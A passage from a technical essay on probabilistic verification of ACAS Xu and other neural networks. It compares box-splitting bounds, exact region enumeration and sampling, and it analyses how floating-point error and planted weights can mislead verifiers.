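| 1,6 | 0% to 1.53% | 1.5 | 47 | 6.3 | 316 |
| 2,2 | 0.84% to 7.59% | 6.8 | 241 | 8.8 | 430 |
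| 2,9 | 0.01% to 4.60% | 4.6 | 249 | 12.0 | 747 |
| 3,1 | 2.79% to 7.67% | 4.9 | 190 | 5.6 | 274 |
| 3,6 | 1.78% to 8.50% | 6.7 | 360 | 10.0 | 577 |
| 3,7 | 0.01% to 7.64% | 7.6 | 386 | 8.6 | 465 |
| 4,1 | 0.00% to 3.83% | 3.8 | 155 | 8.4 | 347 |
| 4,7 | 2.07% to 8.66% | 6.6 | 382 | 10.1 | 436 |
| 5,3 | 0% to 2.66% | 2.7 | 81 | 4.6 | 145 |

Hulls were faster and tighter than ProbStar on every network, but they ran on a powerful graphics card, which ProbStar can't use. The researchers also tuned the hull settings on network 1,6, where the improvement is largest.

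The gaps are still wide. The paper proves that the algorithm can bring the total undecided probability below any chosen threshold, but in the experiments the threshold of 10⁻⁵ applies to each box separately. On network 3,7, the algorithm must have left at least 7,632 boxes undecided, each with a probability below the threshold. About 1.3 percentage points of every gap also seem to come from inputs outside the specification's box, which hold 1.3% of the Gaussian's probability. As printed, the bounds establish which network is worse for only four of the 36 possible pairs, while ProbStar's filtered bounds do so for none.

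Ordinary branch and bound reached the two-hour limit on all nine networks, but this was a basic version that always halves the longest side. Boetius and colleagues choose the side by estimating which cut would tighten the output limits most, which they found works better in practice. Their method also has valid bounds throughout the run, so it can still give a result if it times out. A second test, on ACAS Xu networks retrained with smooth tanh units in place of ReLUs, does report bounds for the basic version. After up to 30 minutes, its gaps ranged from 1.6 to 23 points, compared with 1.4 to 7.8 for hulls.

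Hulls also do poorly on the rocket-landing controllers, which have nine inputs. Their gaps ranged from 8 to 65 points, and a 65-point gap gives almost no information about safety. ProbStar's gaps were wider, from 36 to 83 points.

The experiments probably used the correct version of property 2, even though the paper's wording reverses it, as noted earlier. All nine intervals contain ProbStar's unfiltered estimates from 2023. Under the reversed wording, a violation probability below 9% would also mean that the networks hardly ever advise clear-of-conflict when the intruder is distant and slow, which would make no sense.

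### What plain sampling costs

Sampling estimates a violation rate by running the network on n random inputs and counting the violations. If the true rate is p, the standard error relative to p is √((1 − p)/(np)), so a relative error of 10% requires n to be about 100/p. For a given p, this number doesn't depend on the network's input dimension or its number of regions.

In the ε-ProVe paper, Marzari and colleagues ran an ACAS Xu network on a million random inputs in 0.6 seconds on a desktop computer. At that speed, an estimate with a 10% error takes:

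| Violation rate | Inputs needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,000 | 3 milliseconds |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.06 seconds |
| 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 11 million | 7 seconds |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1 billion | 10 minutes |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 56 billion | 9 hours |

The third and fifth rows use ProbStar's estimates for networks 1,6 and 5,3. StarV's own sampling test ran more slowly and at that speed would take about four minutes to process the 11 million inputs.

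Sampling also makes CountingProVe hard to justify. For property 2 on network 2,1, CountingProVe took 246 minutes to produce an interval of 0.45% to 5.01% for the violation rate. The estimate from the million random inputs was 0.75%, with a 99% margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points. Both results are statistical, but sampling took under a second and gave an interval about 100 times narrower. ε-ProVe is easier to justify because it shows where the safe boxes are, which a plain sample doesn't.

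Boetius and colleagues argue, fairly, that high-risk uses call for bounds that hold with certainty. But raising the confidence of a sampled estimate from 95% to 99.9999% makes its margin of error only two and a half times as wide. For a rate near 1%, a sampled interval at that level is still far narrower than the sound bounds after an hour of box splitting.

### When exact regions are worth their cost

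Computing exact regions has the clearest advantage over sampling when violations are very rare. Bak and colleagues' tool took 408 seconds on the property 2 box for the slowest of the 36 networks. In that time, sampling can test about 680 million inputs, enough to estimate a violation rate of 1.5 in ten million with a 10% error. At lower rates, enumerating the regions should be faster, because its running time doesn't depend on how rare the violations are. Enumeration can also show that the rate is zero, whereas a million samples without a violation show only that the rate is probably below 3 in a million.

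They are also useful when someone needs the violating set itself and not just its size, as in shielding. A list of polytopes can be reused if an auditor changes the assumed distribution of inputs, because the regions stay the same and only the weights need recalculating. A box-splitting program, by contrast, will have concentrated its splitting where the old distribution put most of the probability.

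The two approaches could also be combined. Boetius and colleagues call splitting on hidden units a promising direction, but they are wary of it because it creates regions that aren't boxes and take a lot of computation to integrate over. With five uniform inputs, that computation is small. A program could use boxes to settle the large areas that are plainly safe or plainly violating, then list the exact regions inside the remaining boxes. Each of those boxes is small and should contain few regions, and adding the regions' volumes would close the gap, which further halving can never do.

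## Numerical error in thin regions

A sum of region volumes is exact only if the arithmetic behind it is exact. In practice, programs round numbers, and their LP solvers accept points that slightly violate a constraint. These errors hardly affect a region of ordinary width, but if a region is only a ten-millionth as wide as the input box, they can make the program miss it or compute a volume more than ten times the true one.

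Slivers like this usually fill a negligible part of the box, but they matter when violations are so rare that slivers could account for much of the violation volume. Those are also the cases in which exact regions have the clearest advantage over sampling.

### Where slivers come from

Each split cuts a set along a flat boundary, and some boundaries pass very close to a side or corner of the set. Network 4,2 has 484,555 regions in the property 2 box, so the star algorithm made 484,554 splits. If we scale the box to have sides of length 1, a cube with the volume of an average region is about 0.07 wide. If each cut fell at a random position across a set of that width, about one in 35,000 would leave a piece thinner than 10⁻⁶. There would be about 14 of these slivers, and together they would fill less than a billionth of the box.

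Some networks could have many more slivers. If two units in the same layer have almost the same weights and biases, their boundaries run close together, and the gap between them forms a sliver in every region it crosses.

A violating polytope can also be a sliver inside a region that is not thin, if the output barely crosses the limit. Suppose the specification in the unit-square example required y ≤ 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁷ instead of y ≤ 1/2. When both units are on, y = 2x₁ − 1, so a violation needs x₁ > 1 − 10⁻⁷. The violating set is then almost exactly a strip along the right-hand edge of the square, 1 long and 10⁻⁷ wide.

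### How the strip vanishes or grows elevenfold

LP solvers usually treat a constraint as satisfied if a point violates it by no more than a set tolerance, often about 10⁻⁶. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) allowed 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the numerical error of a verifier that uses the solver Gurobi.

The true area of the strip is 10⁻⁷. If a program takes the strip's corners from LP solutions, the computed corners may lie up to 10⁻⁶ outside it. Moving one long side outward by that much makes the strip 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ wide, so its computed area is eleven times too large. A program may instead exclude flat sets by requiring each region to contain a point at least 10⁻⁶ inside every boundary. The strip contains no such point, so the program treats it as empty and the computed violation rate drops to zero.

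These two errors don't average out, because an area can grow without limit but can't fall below zero. If half of many such strips grew elevenfold and the rest vanished, the computed total would be 5.5 times the true total. The same displacement would change the area of a strip 0.1 wide by only 0.001%.

The tolerance applies to the inequality rather than to distance, so a point allowed to break aα ≤ q by 10⁻⁶ can lie 10⁻⁶/|a| beyond the boundary, where |a| is the length of the vector a. A unit whose z changes slowly might have |a| = 0.01, and its boundary could then be off by 10⁻⁴. Dividing each inequality by |a| before calling the solver keeps this distance within 10⁻⁶.

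Removing redundant inequalities carries a similar risk. Suppose a polytope's inequalities include x₁ ≥ 1 − 10⁻⁷, which forms one of its sides, and x₁ ≥ 1 − 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. Removing the first would let x₁ be lower by only 10⁻⁶, so a program with that tolerance may discard it as redundant, and the strip would again grow elevenfold.

Whether the volume of a sliver that the solver misses is lost depends on the enumeration method. If the star-set program of Bak and colleagues misses a sliver where z is between −10⁻⁷ and 0, it doesn't split the star. The sliver stays in the star, so no volume is lost, but the program uses a slightly wrong output formula there. The program of Drammis and colleagues instead lists patterns, and each pattern's polytope includes an inequality for every unit. If it misses a sliver's pattern, the sliver's volume is lost because the neighbouring polytope excludes it.

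The opposite mistake, keeping an empty set, does less harm. The conditions x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≥ 10⁻⁶ contradict each other, but x₁ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ violates each by only 5 × 10⁻⁷, so a solver may accept it. Drammis and colleagues count a pattern as a region if Gurobi finds a point that satisfies every inequality, with equality allowed, so a boundary that only touches a corner can also produce an extra region. They don't report a tolerance, and their counts of more than 100 million may include some of these empty or flat sets. Such sets would add nothing to a volume as long as the volume step used the original inequalities and recognised the sets as empty or flat.

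### Corners and determinants are more accurate

Geometry software makes much smaller errors than an LP tolerance allows. *Quickhull is Usually Forward Stable* (Koopman and Scholz, 2025) analyses a standard algorithm for finding the convex hull of a set of points in the plane. For points in the unit square, the algorithm's test of which side of a line a point lies on can fail only within about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the line. The paper also shows that moving every point by a small distance moves the hull by at most that distance.

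That result is less reassuring for areas. Widening the strip by 10⁻⁶ is a tiny error in distance, but it makes the area eleven times too large.

Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues used the Qhull package for their fairness volumes, and its manual describes two ways of handling rounding errors. By default, Qhull merges facets that it can't clearly tell apart. The merged facet has an inner and an outer plane, typically separated by about 30 times the largest rounding error in a distance calculation. Qhull can instead "joggle" the input by shifting every coordinate by a small random amount, then trying again with larger shifts if it still detects a problem. The first shift is 30,000 times the largest rounding error. In the manual's test on a cube, shifts of 10⁻¹⁵ failed 98% of the time and shifts of 10⁻¹² failed 0.2% of the time.

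The table assumes a box with sides of length 1 and a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁵ in Qhull's distances.

| Source of error | Typical displacement | Width at which one displaced side changes the volume by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| LP tolerance | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Qhull with joggled input | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Qhull with merged facets | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| Rounding a coordinate in double precision | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁴ |

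Qhull's figures come from experience, and neither method has a guaranteed limit, according to the manual. Narrow shapes also cause trouble when the program computes corners from inequalities. In the manual's test that converts points to inequalities and back, narrow sets of points may lose some corners, and sets far from the origin may gain extra ones. According to Qhull's overview page, errors are likely in some four-dimensional problems if every point has a neighbour within about 10⁻¹³. A program can avoid many of these errors by moving each polytope to the origin and stretching its thin direction before calling Qhull, then dividing the volume by the stretching factor.

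Determinants lose digits because they involve subtracting nearly equal numbers. Koopman and Scholz show that when a and b have small relative errors, the relative error of a − b can be larger by a factor of

(|a| + |b|) / |a − b|.

If two corners are at heights of 0.5 and 0.5000001, subtracting one height from the other can magnify the relative rounding error by a factor of about ten million. Double-precision coordinates have a relative rounding error of about 10⁻¹⁶, so the difference is still accurate to about nine digits. In single precision, the difference could be off by as much as 60%.

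Lawrence's formula has the same weakness, but a good choice of direction helps. For a rectangle of length 1 and width w with one corner at the origin, the direction c = (1, 1) gives the terms 0, −1/2, −w²/2 and (1 + w)²/2, which add up to the area, w. If w is 10⁻⁷, two terms of about 1/2 nearly cancel, and the result loses about seven digits of precision. With c = (1, 1/w), the terms are 0, −w/2, −w/2 and 2w, and almost no precision is lost.

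### What cancels in the sum

The two halves of a split star use the same coefficients for their shared boundary, so if rounding displaces it, one half gains the volume the other loses. In the original unit-square example, the upper triangle and the trapezium share an edge about 0.35 long. Displacing it by 10⁻⁶ moves an area of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ from one to the other. Their total area changes only by about 10⁻¹², where the edge meets the outer boundary.

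This works only if both polytopes keep the same coefficients. If a program drops the inequality from one of them as redundant, the two overlap and the sum counts the overlap twice.

Errors on the outer boundary, between violating and safe inputs, don't cancel. The volume error is approximately the area of that boundary times its displacement. In the unit square, the outer boundary is about 1.2 long, so displacing it by 10⁻⁶ changes the violation rate of 31.25% by about 0.0001 percentage points. For a five-dimensional polytope as wide as an average region, moving all ten faces outward by 10⁻⁶ adds about 0.01% to its volume. The error from dropping a polytope doesn't cancel either, because its neighbours don't grow to fill the gap.

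When a program estimates each polytope's probability by sampling, as ProbStar does, the errors behave differently. Suppose that N polytopes have probabilities p₁, …, p_N and that each estimate has an independent relative error of typical size r. The relative error of the total is then about

r × √(p₁² + … + p_N²) / (p₁ + … + p_N).

If N polytopes have equal probabilities and their estimates have independent errors of typical relative size r, the relative error of the total is typically r/√N. For 10,000 such polytopes and 10% errors, the total is off by about 0.1%. If one polytope holds nearly all the probability, the total is off by about 10%. A shared bias doesn't shrink as polytopes are added, so if every estimate is 10% too high, the total is also 10% too high.

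### Which errors could explain a twentyfold gap

Tran and colleagues say that StarV's exact mode computes the precise probability of a violation, but for network 1,6 the total it computed was about 23 times as high as their sampling estimate. Dropping polytopes can't explain this, because it would make the total too low.

Displaced faces could explain it only if most of the violating probability lay in sets thinner than about 10⁻⁷. That would probably require thousands of such sets, and random cuts would produce only about ten.

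Independent noise spread evenly over all the violating sets is even less plausible, because each estimate would typically have to be off by about 6,000 times its true value.

A shared bias and poor estimates for a few dominant polytopes, both suggested earlier, are more plausible explanations. Neither fits perfectly on its own, but a combination of the two would fit. The total varied between runs, which a constant bias would not cause. Every published total was also too high, whereas independent errors in a few polytopes should sometimes make the total too low.

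### When large regions go missing

Rounding can also hide regions that aren't thin. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a small network in which one unit adds a huge number ω, −ω and 1. The sum should be 1, but double precision keeps only 53 binary digits. If ω is large enough, ω + 1 rounds to ω, and subtracting ω then gives 0, so whether the unit is on or off depends on the order of the additions.

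The network has one input between 0 and 1, and the unit should be on for the lower half of that range. Every input in that half violates the specification, so the true violation rate is about 50%. The verifier MIPVerify reported no violation in any of the researchers' tests with Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK as its solver.

Bak and colleagues' tool, nnenum, handled this network correctly but failed on a slightly modified one. In the modified network, inputs from 0.475 to 0.5 violated the specification. They made up an eighth of the input box, which ran from 0.45 to 0.65, but nnenum reported that the network was safe. Zombori and colleagues also hid the same trick in an image classifier, where brightening one corner pixel changed the classification. In tests on 980 images, nnenum wrongly reported 180 as safe and gave no answer for the other 800. The researchers describe these runs as preliminary and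 did not tune the tool.

Bak and colleagues warned that they did not account for rounding errors, mainly because they knew of no fast LP solver that rounded safely. They used GLPK and noted that Reluplex, Marabou, ERAN and NNV also solve LPs numerically. Their tool's results matched those of the other tools on the ACAS Xu benchmark wherever the others finished. This agreement is good evidence against programming mistakes, but weaker evidence against rounding errors that the tools might share.

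A trained network is unlikely to contain weights of 2⁵⁴, the smallest value of ω in these tests, but an attacker can spread the same factor over many layers. With 50 extra layers, each weight only needs to be about 2, and the attack still worked in most cases at ω = 2⁵⁴ and in every case at larger values.

As a defence, Zombori and colleagues suggest changing every weight by a random amount of up to one part in a billion before verifying the network. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%, but the huge terms no longer cancelled. About half of these changes switched the hidden behaviour off permanently. When the behaviour stayed on, MIPVerify found it for 98.3% of the test images.

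The same idea could test a violation volume. If changing the weights by one part in a billion hardly affects the total, the result is probably stable. A large change in the total would suggest it depends on slivers or on cancelling numbers. The test needs one extra run for each set of changed weights, and it doesn't prove the original total is right.

### Checking that the volumes fill the box

The total-probability check suggested for StarV also works for volumes. The volumes of all the regions, safe and violating, should add up to the volume of the box. A mismatch can reveal dropped regions, double-counted regions, or a bias that affects every volume.

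The check can also help locate an error. At each split, the volumes of the two parts should add up to the volume of the set before the split. A program that measures every intermediate set can find the split where volume was lost, but it has to measure about twice as many sets.

The total can be right even when the violation volume is wrong, because moving the outer boundary between the violating and safe parts of the box adds to one part what it takes from the other. In the unit square, a program that used a limit of 0.6 instead of 0.5 would report a much lower violation rate, but the areas of the four regions would still add up to 1. In Zombori and colleagues' first network, a program that wrongly treated the unit as off everywhere would report a violation rate of zero, although its regions would still fill the whole range from 0 to 1.

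Very small losses are also hard to see in the total. Losing the estimated 14 or so slivers for network 4,2 would change the total only in the tenth decimal place. If a specification's only violations were in one of those slivers, dropping that sliver would lose the entire violation volume and barely affect the check.

Checking the outer boundary requires running the network at each corner of a violating polytope that lies on that boundary. The output at these corners should equal the limit almost exactly. A program can compute it in high precision from the original weights instead of the stored formula for the region. This would catch a displaced boundary or a wrong activation pattern, but not a violating polytope that is missing from the list.

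### Safer bounds and exact arithmetic

Sound bounds don't require a perfect LP solver. Suppose a star has the constraints Aα ≤ q and each coefficient also has a lower and an upper limit. For any list λ of numbers that are zero or positive, every z = cᵢ + Vᵢα on the star satisfies

z ≥ cᵢ − λq + the lowest value of (Vᵢ + λA)α within those limits.

This follows from λAα ≤ λq. An LP solver normally returns a good λ along with its answer. If its λ is slightly wrong, the bound becomes a little looser but remains valid. The program only has to evaluate the right-hand side with outward rounding (lower bounds down, upper bounds up). For 33 constraints and five inputs, this takes roughly 200 multiplications per bound.

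The coefficients cᵢ and Vᵢ need the same care, because the program has already rounded them in earlier layers. Zombori and colleagues noticed this problem in the verifier ReluVal, although their network didn't cause it to give a wrong answer. ReluVal widens its intervals by a fixed amount, regardless of the size of the numbers, and doesn't reliably track rounding in its formulas.

A volume program could also bound the volume of each violating polytope from below and above by measuring it once with every face moved inward by the largest possible error and once with every face moved outward. If that error is 10⁻⁶ and the violating polytopes are as wide as an average region, a violation rate of 2% would be certain to within about 0.0003 percentage points. For the strip in the unit square, the bounds would be correct but of little use, because the lower bound would be zero and the upper bound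 more than eleven times the true area.

Rational arithmetic, which stores every number as an exact fraction, would give the strip's true area. A network's stored weights are binary fractions, so the program can represent them without error. But the arithmetic is slow because the numbers get long. If each weight has 24 binary digits, a product of weights through seven layers can have 168, and a five-by-five determinant of such products about 840. Multiplying two numbers that long by the simple method takes around 200 machine operations instead of one. If the whole enumeration for network 4,2 slowed down by that factor, it would take about a day and a half on one thread instead of 11 minutes.

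Few regions should need exact arithmetic. According to Qhull's manual, Kenneth Clarkson's convex hull program uses it only when a determinant is close to zero. A program that computes region volumes could do the same, using ordinary arithmetic with safe error bounds and switching to exact fractions when the bounds don't determine a sign or a volume accurately enough. If only a few dozen regions out of half a million are thin enough to need fractions, the extra time should be small.

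### The network that actually runs

Exact arithmetic gives the right answer for the real-valued network, the function its weights define. The network that runs on a computer rounds at every step, so it computes a slightly different function. Its output isn't exactly affine even within a single region, where no unit switches. Jia and Rinard changed one pixel by less than a millionth and saw the output fluctuate irregularly, although no unit switched on or off.

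They used this effect to find inputs that a verifier had wrongly ruled out. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change would alter the classification. They then took the change that came closest to altering it and randomly adjusted it by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel. This changed the classification in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 64 images and five ways of running the network. The networks were trained and had no planted weights.

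The five versions gave different results even though they used the same weights. One version, which uses a faster convolution method that rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82 successes. The violation volume of a deployed network therefore depends on the software and hardware that run it.

Rounding makes a negligible difference to most violation rates. If it can shift the outer boundary by 10⁻⁶, and the boundary is as large as one face of the input box, it could change whether about one input in a million violates the specification. That hardly affects a rate of 2%, but it is several hundred times ProbStar's estimate for network 5,3. Network 5,3 could therefore violate property 2 in exact arithmetic but not in a particular implementation, or the reverse.

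Approximate methods are partly protected from numerical error because they leave cases close to the limit undecided. Jia and Rinard found that CROWN could prove 29 of 32 original digit images safe but none of the darkened ones, so it produced no false proofs for these networks. However, they made it produce a false proof for a network built for that purpose.

Their most complete remedy is to round every activation to a multiple of a fixed step that is larger than any possible numerical error, so that the verifier and the running network compute identical values. The network has to be trained for this, though, and researchers know less about training such networks to be robust. Rounding also turns each affine piece into a staircase, so the polytopes described here would no longer give the network's exact violation volume.
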